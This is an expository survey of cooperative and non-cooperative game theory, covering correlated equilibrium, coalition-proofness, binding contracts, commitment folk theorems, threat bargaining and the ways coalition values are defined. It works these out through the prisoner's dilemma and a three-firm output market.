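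The mediator's advice cannot secure permanent peace, which would give each country 6, because a country that felt sure of the other's restraint would mobilise. Suppose the mediator recommends each one-sided mobilisation with probability p, and peace with probability 1 − 2p. A country that hears "refrain" will obey only if 2p + 6(1 − 2p) is at least 7(1 − 2p), which means p must be at least 1/4. At p = 1/4, peace holds half the time and each country gets 5.25, the most that any correlated equilibrium can give both.

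The mediator needs no power to punish, but both countries must trust it to draw honestly and to keep each instruction private. If both saw the whole draw, they would not both comply when it told both to refrain.

Two players cannot replace the mediator by talking directly, because both end up with the same record of the conversation, so what they do next must be a Nash equilibrium. Larger groups can, because some members can exchange messages that the others don't hear. Gerardi's *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information* (2000) shows that with five or more players, and payoffs that are rational numbers, conversation alone can produce every correlated equilibrium.

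Even a perfect mediator could not help the three firms. Suppose a mediator recommends outputs q₁, q₂ and q₃, possibly at random, and every firm wants to obey. A small increase in firm i's output changes its profit at the rate 12 − Q − qᵢ. For obedience to be best, this rate must average zero across the cases in which firm i is told to produce qᵢ, or at most zero if qᵢ is 0. Let dᵢ = qᵢ − 3 be the difference from the equilibrium output, and let D be the sum of the three differences. The rate is then −(dᵢ + D). Multiplying by dᵢ and averaging shows that dᵢ(dᵢ + D) averages zero or less for each firm. Summing over the firms, d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + D² averages zero or less. Squares cannot be negative, so every dᵢ must be zero, and the mediator can only recommend 3, 3, 3.

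In 1987, Aumann gave another reason to care about correlated equilibrium, one that does not involve a mediator. If players start from the same probabilities, and both those probabilities and the players' rationality are common knowledge, their choices will form a correlated equilibrium. Nash equilibrium needs stronger assumptions about what players know about one another's beliefs.

### Agreements that a group might break

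Players who can talk can also plan to break an agreement together, and Nash equilibrium does not rule this out. Aumann's *Acceptable points in general cooperative n-person games* (1959) proposed a stricter test called strong equilibrium. A combination of strategies is a strong equilibrium if no coalition can make all its members better off by changing their strategies while everyone else's stay fixed. A coalition can be a single player, so every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

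The prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium. The only candidate is its one Nash equilibrium, in which both suspects confess, but both would do better if they switched to silence together.

Many games have no strong equilibrium. A strong equilibrium must be a Nash equilibrium from which no coalition can gain by deviating. This includes the grand coalition, so no other outcome can make everyone better off. A game therefore has no strong equilibrium if, at every Nash equilibrium, some other outcome would make all players better off. The three-firm market is one such game, because all three firms earn more at 2 units each than at the equilibrium of 3 units each.

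Aumann himself was interested in games that players repeat forever, where threats about future rounds can sustain cooperation that would fail in a single round. For example, two players might repeat the prisoner's dilemma forever, each planning to stay silent until the other confesses and to confess in every round after that. Each then averages 3 a round. Neither gains in the long run by deviating alone, and no joint plan gives both more than 3.

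For a single round, strong equilibrium seems to ask too much. The suspects' joint switch to silence counts against confessing, though neither suspect would go through with it. Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston dealt with this in 1987 by defining coalition-proof equilibrium, which counts a joint deviation only if it would itself hold together. Their definition builds up from small groups to large ones:

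- With one player, a choice is coalition-proof if it is that player's best choice.
- With two players, a combination is coalition-proof if it is a Nash equilibrium and no other Nash equilibrium is better for both.
- With more players, a combination must first pass a test for every smaller group. The group's part must be coalition-proof in the game that its members face when everyone outside keeps to the agreement. The combination is coalition-proof if it passes and no other combination that passes is better for every player.

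Both prisoners confessing is coalition-proof in the prisoner's dilemma because it is the only Nash equilibrium. Producing 3 each is also coalition-proof in the three-firm market. If firm 3 stayed at 3, firms 1 and 2 would gain by cutting output to 2.25 each, but either could then raise its profit from about 10.1 to 11.4 by producing 3.375 while the other stayed at 2.25. With firm 3 at 3, the only pair of outputs that neither firm would change on its own is 3 and 3.

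| | Prisoner's dilemma | Three-firm market | Aumann's 1990 game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Both confess | 3, 3, 3 | Both risky, both safe, and one mixed |
| Strong equilibrium | None | None | Both risky |
| Coalition-proof equilibrium | Both confess | 3, 3, 3 | Both risky |

As the last column shows, the two group concepts both reject safe play because the two players could agree on something better, and both assume the players would keep that agreement. Aumann later disputed that assumption. Clark and colleagues make the connection themselves, and in their version of the game most pairs who had agreed on the better equilibrium did not reach it. Coalition-proofness is therefore more convincing as a way to rule out agreements that some group would certainly undermine than as a prediction that people who can talk will find the best equilibrium.

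Coalition-proof equilibria can also fail to exist when there are three or more players. Suppose three people each write down a way to divide a dollar. If at least two write the same division, it takes effect. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. In any division that takes effect, somebody gets a positive share, say person 3. Persons 1 and 2 can then both write a new division that splits person 3's share between them. Neither would gain by abandoning the new division alone, so their deviation is self-enforcing and the original division is not coalition-proof. If no division takes effect, any two people can gain by agreeing on one.

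The definition also applies a weaker test to the pair's new deal than to the old one. The test covers whether person 1 or person 2 would abandon the new deal alone, but not whether person 3 could win one of them back with a better offer. Person 3 has good reason to make such an offer, since a few cents are better than nothing, and talk alone cannot bind the pair to refuse it.

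## Agreements that can be enforced

The three firms' pact to make 2 units each fails because nothing stops a firm from making 4. Game theorists call an agreement binding if something outside the modelled choices, such as a court, enforces it, so that breaking it is not an option. A strategic form can represent a binding agreement either by removing the strategies that the agreement forbids or by keeping them and changing the payoffs through payments and penalties.

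### What "binding" assumes

For an agreement to bind, its parties must be able to describe the relevant actions in advance, and an outsider must be able to observe those actions and enforce the terms, at no cost, against everyone who signed. P2P Foundation's *Cooperative vs Non-Cooperative Games* defines a game as cooperative only if costlessly enforceable agreements can cover everything that the players' actions affect and that any player cares about.

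Commitments can fail to specify what each party must do, even when everybody wants to keep their word. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes two retailers that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. Each price would have to be $50 below the other, so no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, and a court could not work out what either shop should charge.

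An employer and a worker can write the wage and hours into a contract, but a judge can seldom tell how hard someone worked. Contracts therefore cover only part of the employment relationship, and the rest is better modelled as choices that each side makes separately.

Enforcing an agreement requires an authority above the parties. In *War and Peace*, Aumann (2005) gives the example of a country with a court system, where players can reach cooperative outcomes by contract. Two countries disputing territory have no such court. A court may refuse to enforce an agreement among the three firms, since competition law in many countries makes cartel agreements void.

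The cost of an enforceable agreement comes out of the gains from making it. A cartel raises the firms' total profit from 27 to 36, so they would not sign a contract that cost more than 9 to draft and police. Kalai and colleagues note that people pay lawyers to ensure that an agreement has well-defined consequences.

Finally, suppose the court can enforce the agreement against firms 1 and 2 but not against firm 3, which is abroad. Firms 1 and 2 must keep to 2 units each while firm 3 makes 4. Firms 1 and 2 then earn 8 each, less than the 9 they would have earned without an agreement.

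### Contracts in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose a lawyer offers the two suspects in the prisoner's dilemma a contract that forbids confession and takes effect only if both sign. If both sign, they get 3 each. If either refuses, both confess and get 1 each. A suspect therefore never loses by signing and gains if the other signs too. The contract must require both signatures because a suspect who alone gave up the option to confess would get 0.

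Such a contract settles the dilemma because it fixes the actions themselves. Many real contracts instead leave people free to act as they like and attach payments to what they do. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2005) studied players who make binding offers of payment to one another before they play. They found that the outcome need not be efficient, meaning that it can leave joint gains unclaimed, even when players are fully informed and contracts cost nothing. Economists had long expected such contracts to work as well as ones that fix actions, usually citing Ronald Coase's 1960 argument that people who can bargain freely over clear rights will reach an efficient outcome.

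The main example is a prisoner's dilemma about a shared good. Two people can each contribute one unit at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3. If both contribute, each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. If only one contributes, that person gets −1 and the other gets 4. In the only equilibrium, neither contributes.

Suppose each now promises the other a payment of 2 for contributing. Neither then loses anything by contributing, whatever the other does, and both contributing becomes an equilibrium. But the promises are not stable. If person 2's promise stays the same, person 1 can do better by instead promising person 2 a payment of 1.1 for every unit that either contributes.

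| Who contributes | No payments | Each pays the other 2 for contributing | Person 1 instead pays 1.1 for every unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1.8, 2.2 |
| Only person 1 | −1, 4 | 1, 2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Only person 2 | 4, −1 | 2, 1 | 2.9, 0.1 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the last column, person 1 does better by not contributing, whatever person 2 does. Person 2 sees this and contributes, since 0.1 is better than 0. Person 1 ends up with 2.9 instead of 2, and the total falls from 4 to 3. The new promise works because it lowers person 1's payoff from contributing, which cancels part of the reward that person 2 had offered.

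Jackson and Wilkie turn this manoeuvre into a general test for two-player games. They define a player's solo payoff as the most that the player could secure if nobody else could offer payments. A player who expected less than that could announce payments that cancel the other's promises and add their own best solo plan. An outcome in which both players make definite offers can therefore last only if it gives each of them at least their solo payoff. In the example, each person's solo payoff is 3, but the two can never earn more than 4 between them, so no such outcome can last. The only equilibria have them choosing their offers at random, and all are inefficient.

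Whether side payments can support silence depends on the payoffs. With the suspects' payoffs, they just can, because the solo payoff is 3, the same as each suspect gets from mutual silence. Each suspect promises to pay the other 1 if he confesses while the other stays silent. This cuts a lone confessor's payoff from 4 to 3, so neither gains by confessing.

Contracts can also eliminate an efficient equilibrium that a game would have without them. Jackson and Wilkie describe a game with an efficient equilibrium that pays each player 2, and two other combinations of actions that pay one player 3 and the other nothing. Each player can promise to pay the other a large sum after playing any action except the one that leads to their own 3, and can add a small reward for the other player to go along. The efficient equilibrium therefore does not survive. Courts might refuse to enforce a promise that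 depends only on the promiser's own action, because the other side gives nothing in return. Jackson and Wilkie answer that players can get much the same effect by making the payment vary slightly with what the other side does.

However, Jackson and Wilkie find that side payments do lead to efficient play in some models of shared resources and some models of price competition between firms, and their results are more favourable with three or more players. *Alternate contracts for side payments*, a later paper on two-player games, finds more efficiency when the players take turns making offers than when they make them simultaneously. The procedure for making offers therefore seems to matter as much as the enforcement, and a modeller who assumes only that the players can sign contracts cannot yet predict the outcome.

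Fligler (2026), in *Preplay Losing Contracts*, drops the payments between players. Under a losing contract, a player who defects gives something up and nobody else receives it. In Fligler's version of the dilemma, each suspect's payoff is 11 minus the years served:

| | Suspect 2 stays silent | Suspect 2 confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Suspect 1 stays silent** | 10, 10 | 1, 11 |
| **Suspect 1 confesses** | 11, 1 | 6, 6 |

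Confessing gains a suspect 1 if the other is silent and 5 if the other confesses. The contract adds six years to the sentence of anyone who confesses, which outweighs both gains. Against a silent partner, the payoff is now 5 from confessing and 10 from silence. Against a confessor, it is 0 from confessing and 1 from silence. Both suspects therefore stay silent, and neither serves the extra years. They have no reason to haggle over the size of the penalty, because any penalty above 5 has the same effect.

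Fligler proves a version for any finite number of players, provided joint cooperation gives the largest total payoff. With the right penalties, no group can gain by defecting together, even if its members can pay one another. Fligler also calls signing strictly dominant when the contract takes effect only if everyone signs. By the usual definition it is only weakly dominant, because one player's signature changes nothing when someone else refuses.

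The three firms could use the same device. A firm gains at most 4 by overproducing while its rivals keep to 2 units, so a fine above 4 would hold all three to the pact. But the fine has to be irrevocable. If all three broke the pact at once, they would all want to cancel the fines, so a contract they could cancel together would not deter them. Depositing money with a third party instructed not to return it to a firm that overproduces would work better than a promise to pay.

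### Commitments that depend on other commitments

The lawyer's contract in the prisoner's dilemma worked because each suspect's promise depended on the other's signature. Retailers also make conditional promises. A shop that offers to match any competitor's price commits to a rule rather than a fixed price. Economists showed in 1986 that when all sellers make this offer, charging the monopoly price becomes a dominant strategy for each.

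Conditional promises can easily contradict each other. If one suspect promises to do whatever the other does, and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of actions keeps both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by letting a commitment depend on the other player's commitment, but not on the action that results from it. Each player picks a commitment device, such as a contract, an advertisement or an agent with instructions. Every device must specify one action against each device the other player might pick. The scheme is voluntary because a player can also choose an action without using a device, and the other player's device cannot detect that action in advance.

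Their example is a divorce with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. If both hire flexible lawyers, both get 3. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer, or acts aggressively without a lawyer, meets aggression and gets 1. A spouse who cooperates without a lawyer gets 0. Hiring flexible lawyers is therefore an equilibrium, so the spouses can cooperate even though they play the game only once.

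How far can this go? Call a player's security level the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold them, whatever they do in response. The commitment folk theorem covers every two-player game with finitely many strategies. For each such game there is a single voluntary set of devices whose equilibria produce every pair of average payoffs that the players could reach by acting jointly, as long as each player gets at least their security level. The proof builds the devices directly:

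1. Each player submits a proposed lottery over combinations of actions, a number between 0 and 1, and a fall-back action.
2. If the two proposed lotteries are the same, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and use the remainder to draw an outcome from that lottery.
3. If the proposals differ, both players carry out their fall-back actions.

In equilibrium, both players propose the same lottery, choose their numbers uniformly at random, and choose the fall-back that holds the other to their security level. Neither player can bias the draw, because adding any fixed number to a uniformly random one and dropping the whole part gives another uniformly random number. A player who proposes a different lottery gets no more than their security level.

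The same paper gives a game in which the lottery matters. Two players each choose to fight or give way. They get 2 each if both fight and 0 each if both give way. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by fighting, whatever the other does, so a mediator who can only advise cannot get them more than 2 each. With commitment devices, they can let a fair coin decide which of them fights, for an expected payoff of 5 each.

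The theorem shows what is mathematically possible, but leaves open which devices people would find natural. It also allows a great many equilibria. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office with a large stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think cheap talk solves much of this problem in practice, because people can discuss which contract to sign. A later paper, *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), extends the result to players with private information, who must also have a reason to reveal it truthfully.

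### Repetition in place of a court

Players who meet repeatedly can punish one another, which can take the place of a court. Aumann compares repetition to an enforcement mechanism and gives the example of two players, Rowena and Colin. Rowena chooses either an even division, which gives each player 10, or a greedy one, which gives her 100 and Colin 1. At the same time, Colin chooses whether to accept the division or punish Rowena, and punishing leaves both with nothing. If they play only once, Rowena is greedy and Colin accepts.

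If they play every year, Colin can threaten to punish Rowena forever after her first greedy division. She would then gain 90 once from being greedy and lose 10 in every later year. If a dollar next year is worth d dollars to her today, those later losses are worth 10d/(1 − d) today, which is at least 90 only if d is at least 0.9. If d is lower, she will take the 100.

The same arithmetic applies to the three firms. Suppose they agree to make 2 units each and to go back to 3 each forever if anyone ever makes more. Cheating raises a firm's profit from 12 to 16 once and lowers it from 12 to 9 in every later year. The agreement holds if 3d/(1 − d) is at least 4, so d must be at least 4/7, or about 0.57. The firms do not need to know who cheated, because they can work out total output from the market price and the punishment falls on everyone.

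Their threat is believable, because making 3 units is each firm's best response once the others do the same. Colin's threat is weaker, because punishing forever costs him money every year. In 1976 Aumann and the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, and independently Ariel Rubinstein, showed how to make such threats believable. Colin punishes Rowena only until her greed has become unprofitable, and if he fails to punish her, she punishes him, and so on. Aumann compares this to a driver who does not offer a policeman a bribe, and a policeman who would not accept one, each because the other might report him.

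The general result is called the folk theorem, because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. It applies to any game that the same players repeat forever, provided they see everything that has happened and care enough about the future. The average payoffs they can reach in equilibrium are then all the feasible combinations that give every player at least their security level. Feasible payoffs include averages over time, such as those from alternating between two outcomes. For two players, the commitment folk theorem yields the same combinations in a single play.

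Repetition thus removes the need for a court, but the players must still observe one another's actions, and they must also be patient.

It also leaves a very large set of possible payoffs. Ehud Kalai shows this with a seller and a buyer who meet every day. The price is fixed. The seller chooses high, medium or low quality, and the buyer decides whether to buy without seeing the quality.

| | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
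|---|---|---|
| Buyer buys, high quality | 0 | 3 |
| Buyer buys, medium quality | 3 | 2 |
| Buyer buys, low quality | 4 | 0 |
| Buyer does not buy | 0 | 0 |

The buyer can hold the seller to 0 by not buying, and the seller can hold the buyer to 0 by supplying low quality. Both security levels are therefore 0, which rules out no average of the four rows, so every such average is an equilibrium payoff. Medium quality every day gives the seller 3 and the buyer 2, while alternating between high and medium gives them 1.5 and 2.5. The seller could even supply high quality forever and earn nothing, because the buyer would stop buying after any lapse, and a one-day gain of 4 does not change an average over infinitely many days. Medium quality gives the largest total, 5, but the theorem does not single it out. Kalai uses the example to ask which equilibrium and which average payoffs the two should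 select.

### How threats shape the bargain

Players who can sign a binding contract must still choose among the many that would be better for them than none. Their choice depends partly on what each could do without a deal. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier theory of bargaining to cover threats. Each player first chooses a threat, which is a strategy, possibly random, to carry out if talks fail. The two threats determine what each player would get without a deal, and the players then divide the gains from agreement according to Nash's bargaining solution. Both choose their threats knowing how they will affect the division.

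If payoff is transferable, the calculation is simple. Let M be the largest total the two players can earn, and let t₁ and t₂ be their payoffs if they carry out their threats. They split the gain over the threats equally, so player 1 gets

t₁ + (M − t₁ − t₂)/2 = M/2 + (t₁ − t₂)/2,

and player 2 gets M/2 − (t₁ − t₂)/2. Only the difference between the threat payoffs affects the shares. Player 1 wants it as large as possible and player 2 wants it as small as possible, so the choice of threats is a game of pure opposition.

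*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) includes an example with two hot-dog vendors. Each sets up a cart at either the airport, which has 80 customers, or the beach, which has 200. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1.

| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor 1 at the airport** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
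| **Vendor 1 at the beach** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

The beach is the better choice for each vendor whatever the other does, so without a contract both go there and earn 300 and 100. Their largest total is 680, with vendor 1 at the beach and vendor 2 at the airport. The division of this total depends on vendor 1's payoff minus vendor 2's in each cell, which is 80 and 40 in the top row and 520 and 200 in the bottom row. Vendor 1 threatens to go to the beach, where both differences are larger, and vendor 2 threatens the same to keep the difference down to 200. Vendor 1 therefore gets half the total plus half this difference, 340 + 100 = 440, and vendor 2 gets 340 − 100 = 240. In practice, vendor 2 earns 80 at the airport, and vendor 1 pays vendor 2 another 160 out of the 600 earned at the beach.

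Kalai and Kalai call this division the coco value, short for cooperative-competitive. They split every two-player game into a team game, in which both players get the average of their two payoffs, and a competitive game, in which player 1 gets half the difference and player 2 loses the same amount. The coco value adds the best result of the team game, here 340 each, to the value of the competitive game, here 100 for vendor 1 and −100 for vendor 2. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013) shows that the major theories of bargaining and arbitration with variable threats, which Nash, Harsanyi, Howard Raiffa and Selten developed separately, all give this answer when payoff is transferable.

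The agreement between the theories depends on side payments. If the vendors can sign contracts but cannot pay each other, the best they can do is take turns at the beach in some proportion. From the same threats, Nash's solution gives them equal turns and average payoffs of 420 and 140, while a rule that equalises their gains gives 360 and 160. The coco value also assumes that payoffs are in money and that the players are indifferent to risk.

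In the vendors' game the best threats are the equilibrium strategies, but in Rowena and Colin's game they are not. When Rowena and Colin play once, the equilibrium gives her 100 and him 1, which is the largest total they can get, so a bargain that starts from the equilibrium leaves Colin with 1. But suppose he can bind himself to punish her unless they reach a deal, even though he would not want to carry out the threat. Then both get nothing without a deal, and the coco value gives them 50.5 each.

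In *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*, Ray objects to building theories on threats of this kind. When two firms compete in outputs, either can produce so much that the other earns nothing. Ray argues that a firm still should not sign for less than its Nash equilibrium profit, because it can credibly expect that much if it breaks off the talks. With the price rule 12 − Q and only two firms, each makes 4 units in equilibrium and earns 16, so by this reasoning neither would accept less than 16 of the 36 they can earn together. Nash assumes that an outsider will enforce players' threats as well as their agreements, while Ray assumes that an outsider will enforce only agreements.

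## What a coalition is worth

To bargain over their contract, each of the two hot-dog vendors needed to know how much they would get if the talks failed. With three or more players, any group can leave the talks together, so the coalition form lists how much each group would get if it did.

### The definition

With transferable payoff, a function v gives each coalition S its value v(S). By convention, the empty coalition is worth zero, so a game with three players needs seven numbers and a game with ten needs 1,023.

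Without transferable payoff, each coalition S instead has a set V(S) of payoff combinations, each listing one payoff per member. Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, treats transferable payoff as the special case in which V(S) contains every division of a fixed total. One of Ray's examples is a team that sells its output at a fixed price. If the members can split the proceeds as they like, the total is enough to determine V(S). If a rule forces equal shares, a team of three with proceeds of 60 can give its members 20 each, but not 30, 20 and 10.

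Modellers usually expect a coalition form to be superadditive, which means that two coalitions with no members in common never lose by merging:

v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T).

The usual argument is that a merged coalition can always keep doing what its two parts did before. This is sound as long as everyone else also keeps doing what they did before, but in the three-firm market they do not.

### Why the number contains a guess

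Let x be a joint strategy for coalition S, let y be a joint strategy for everyone else, and let U(x, y) be the resulting total payoff to S. The strategic form gives U(x, y) for every pair of x and y. To reduce these payoffs to one number, the modeller can let S choose the best x, but must also choose a y.

Sometimes the choice of y makes no difference. Suppose people choose a town to live in and pay only for that town's park. What the residents of other towns spend doesn't affect them, so a group's value is the same whatever outsiders do. Ray also lists voting and trade in goods that people already own as cases where a coalition form works well. But if people pay for clean air, a group's payoff depends on how much outsiders pay. *The core of an economy with multilateral environmental externalities* (Chander and Tulkens, 1997), which studies pollution that crosses borders, points out that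 each coalition's value has to reflect the behaviour of the countries outside it.

The three firms together are worth 36 on any assumption, but the rest of the list depends on the guess.

### Assuming the worst

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the outsiders act together and do S as much harm as they can. Aumann distinguished two versions of this in 1959. The alpha value is the most that S can guarantee itself, whatever the outsiders do:

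α(S) = max over x of [min over y of U(x, y)].

The beta value is the most that the outsiders cannot prevent S from getting:

β(S) = min over y of [max over x of U(x, y)].

α(S) is the most that coalition S can guarantee itself if it commits to a strategy first and the outsiders respond with the most damaging one. β(S) is the lowest payoff the outsiders can hold S to if they commit first and S chooses its best response. S does at least as well responding as committing, so β(S) is always at least α(S).

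Alpha and beta can differ widely. In Matching Pennies, if neither person can randomise, person 1 can guarantee only −1, because person 2 could pick the side that beats any choice known in advance. But person 2 cannot hold person 1 below +1, because person 1 could match any choice known in advance. If both can randomise, alpha and beta are both 0. This is an instance of von Neumann's minimax theorem, which also applies to coalitions. Alpha and beta are equal whenever there are finitely many strategies, payoff is transferable, and the members of each side can coordinate their random choices.

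Without transferable payoff, what a coalition can guarantee itself can differ from what outsiders cannot prevent it from getting, even when everyone can randomise. Suppose two partners jointly show heads or tails, and an outsider also shows heads or tails. If the coins match, each partner gets 1. If they differ, partner 1 gets 0 and partner 2 gets 1 when the outsider showed heads, and the reverse when the outsider showed tails.

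Suppose the partners show heads with probability p. Partner 1 then averages p against an outsider who always shows heads, and partner 2 averages 1 − p against one who always shows tails, so the most they can both guarantee is 1/2 each. But if the outsider commits to showing heads with some probability r, the partners can do the same. Each partner then loses out with probability r(1 − r), which is never more than 1/4, so the outsider cannot stop them from getting 3/4 each. If the partners could pay each other, they could guarantee 3/4 each, because showing heads half the time guarantees them 1.5 in total, which they could split equally.

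In the three-firm market, alpha and beta are both 0 for any coalition S of one or two firms. If S makes x units and the outsiders make y, S earns x(12 − x − y). For any positive x, the outsiders can make enough to push the price to zero or below, so S can guarantee itself only 0, by producing nothing. If the outsiders make 12 units, S can do no better than 0.

This assumes that the outsiders can flood the market. For a pair of firms, the only outsider is the third firm, which must be able to make 12 units on its own. Suppose instead that each firm has a capacity of 6. No firm wants to make more than 6, so the Nash equilibrium is still 3 units each. But the worst that firm 3 can do to the other two is to make 6 units. If they make x units between them, they then earn x(6 − x), which is at most 9, when x = 3. The capacity limit therefore raises the pair's alpha and beta values from 0 to 9,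 even though it doesn't affect how the firms compete.

Flooding the market also hurts the firms that do it. If two firms together make 12 units while the third makes none, the price is zero and they earn nothing from sales, when they could have earned 9 each in equilibrium. More than 400 of the 740 pages of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book concern zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so the worst case is the natural one to expect. When they turned to general games, they admitted that outsiders would rather help themselves than harm S. They kept the worst-case assumption anyway, arguing that a threat of harm can induce the other side to pay compensation, and that the real justification would be "success in examples".

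Ray finds neither defence satisfactory. A pessimistic value is also risky, because a modeller who understates what coalition S could get by leaving will conclude that S would accept agreements it would actually reject.

### Assuming that outsiders look after themselves

The gamma and delta values replace the hostile outsiders with ordinary payoff-maximising ones. S acts as a single player that maximises its members' total payoff, and it plays a Nash equilibrium against the outsiders:

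- For the gamma value, each outsider acts alone. γ(S) = U(x*, y*), where x* is S's best joint response to y*, and each outsider's part of y* is that outsider's own best response to everyone else.
- For the delta value, the outsiders also act as one. δ(S) = U(x*, y*), where x* is S's best joint response to y*, and y* is the outsiders' best joint response to x*.

If a game has several such equilibria, *A Generalised λ-Core Concept for Normal Form Games* (Chakrabarti, Gilles and Mallozzi, 2024) uses the one that is best for S.

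To find these values for the market, suppose it has two separate sellers, one of which may be a pair of firms acting together. Each seller's best output is half the difference between 12 and what the other makes. If both make q, then q = (12 − q)/2, so q = 4. Total output is 8, the price is 4, and each seller earns 16. By the same steps, with m sellers, each seller's output and the price both equal 12/(m + 1), and each seller earns 144/(m + 1)². This profit is 36 with one seller, 16 with two and 9 with three.

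A pair always faces one outsider, so it is worth 16 under both assumptions. A single firm is worth 9 if its two rivals act separately and 16 if they act together.

| Assumption about outsiders | One firm | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha: they do their worst after S commits | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| Beta: they do their worst before S responds | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| Gamma: each maximises its own profit | 9 | 16 | 36 |
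| Delta: together they maximise their joint profit | 16 | 16 | 36 |

The gamma values are not superadditive, since two firms are worth 9 + 9 = 18 separately but only 16 as a pair. When firms 1 and 2 merge, they cut their combined output from 6 to 4 to raise the price. They would gain if firm 3 stayed at 3 units, but firm 3 responds to the higher price by raising its output to 4. The pair might like to commit to making 6 units, but it can't in equilibrium, because given firm 3's output, it earns more by producing less.

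Under delta, the shortfall is even larger. The three firms are worth 16 each, or 48 in total, but the whole market can yield only 36. Each firm's 16 assumes that the other two have formed a coalition, which cannot be true for all three at once.

Alpha values, by contrast, are always superadditive. If S and T merge, each can still use the strategy that guaranteed its own value, and that guarantee holds whatever anyone else does.

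How much the four assumptions differ depends on details that the coalition form discards. Chan (2024), in *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts*, compares competition in outputs with competition in prices. If our three firms set prices, any two separate sellers would undercut each other until the price reached zero. Every coalition of one or two firms would then be worth 0 under gamma and delta as well as under alpha and beta. The coalition form 0, 0, 36 can therefore describe three firms facing either threats that nobody would carry out or an ordinary price war.

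*Cooperative oligopoly games* (2011) treats the outsiders' grouping as random instead of choosing between gamma and delta, because working out which groups the outsiders will form is so hard to compute in general that firms may not be able to do it. If firm 1 thought its rivals equally likely to act together or apart, and found out which before setting its output, its value would be halfway between 9 and 16, or 12.5. This approach still requires a guess about the probabilities.

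### Letting the coalition move first

Under gamma, S and the outsiders choose at the same time. Under the lambda value, which Chakrabarti and colleagues credit to Currarini and Marini, each outsider still acts alone, but S commits to its strategy first. If a pair of firms commits to x units, firm 3 makes (12 − x)/2, and the pair earns x(12 − x)/2, which is at most 18, at x = 6. If a single firm commits to x, its two rivals make (12 − x)/3 each, and it earns x(12 − x)/3, which is at most 12. Compared with gamma, committing first therefore raises a single firm's profit by 3 and a pair's by 2.

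The original definition works only if the outsiders have exactly one equilibrium for every strategy S might commit to. The market meets this condition, but many games do not. Chakrabarti and colleagues drop the condition. Their generalised lambda value uses the equilibrium that is best for S if the outsiders have several, and is minus infinity if they have none. This value is defined for any game, but it is somewhat optimistic because the outsiders need not play the equilibrium that is best for S.

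Their paper also contains an example in which superadditivity fails if each coalition is assumed to move first. Two players choose numbers a₁ and a₂ between 0 and 1, and player 1 gets a₁(1 − a₁ − 2a₂), while player 2 gets a₂(1 − a₂ − 2a₁). If player 1 commits to 1/2, player 2 does best to choose 0, and player 1 gets 1/4. Player 2 could also get 1/4 by moving first, so their separate values add up to 1/2, but together they can never earn more than 1/4. Each value is correct if that player moves first, but they can't both move first.

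### Counting what a threat costs

Harsanyi proposed another repair in 1963, which keeps the threats but makes the coalition take account of what they cost. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, explain the fault in the alpha values with a small game:

| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays top** | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| **Player 1 plays bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

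Player 1 can guarantee 1 by playing top. Player 2 can guarantee only 0, because player 1 might play bottom. The alpha values are therefore 1 for player 1, 0 for player 2 and 6 for both together. But player 1 cannot play top and bottom at once. Player 1's value is based on player 1 playing top to earn money, while player 2's is based on player 1 playing bottom and giving up money to hurt player 2.

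Harsanyi followed Nash's treatment of threats in two-player games, where only the difference between the players' payoffs matters. In Kohlberg and Neyman's version, each coalition has a threat power t(S), the largest difference it can guarantee between its total payoff and the outsiders' total. In the game above, player 1 can guarantee a difference of 0 by playing bottom, so the two players split the 6 equally. Suppose instead that playing bottom against left lowers player 1's payoff by 1. The alpha values stay the same, but player 1's threat power falls to −1, so player 1 gets only 2.5 and player 2 gets 3.5.

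In the three-firm market, if S makes x units and the outsiders make y, the difference between their profits is

(x − y)(12 − x − y) = x(12 − x) − y(12 − y).

Each side can therefore choose its threat regardless of the other's, and the best threat is to make 6 units, as if it had the market to itself. The price is then zero, both sides earn nothing, and t(S) = 0 whether S contains one firm or two. This matches the alpha and beta values only because all the firms have the same costs.

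Suppose there are just two firms, and firm 1 produces for free while firm 2 spends 2 per unit. Either firm can still hold the other to zero profit by flooding the market, so both alpha values are 0 and don't reflect firm 1's lower costs. The firms' threat powers differ because firm 1 would earn 36 as a monopolist and firm 2 would earn 25, which makes t({1}) = 36 − 25 = 11. Nash's rule for dividing the 36 gives firm 1 half of it plus half of the 11, or 23.5, and gives firm 2 the other 12.5.

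Threat powers are not strictly a coalition form, because a coalition form gives the empty coalition a worth of 0. A coalition's threat power is minus that of its outsiders, so the empty coalition in the three-firm market has −36. *Games of threats* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2018) shows that threat powers still lead to a unique division under a few natural conditions. Each player receives an average of the threat powers of the coalitions that include them.

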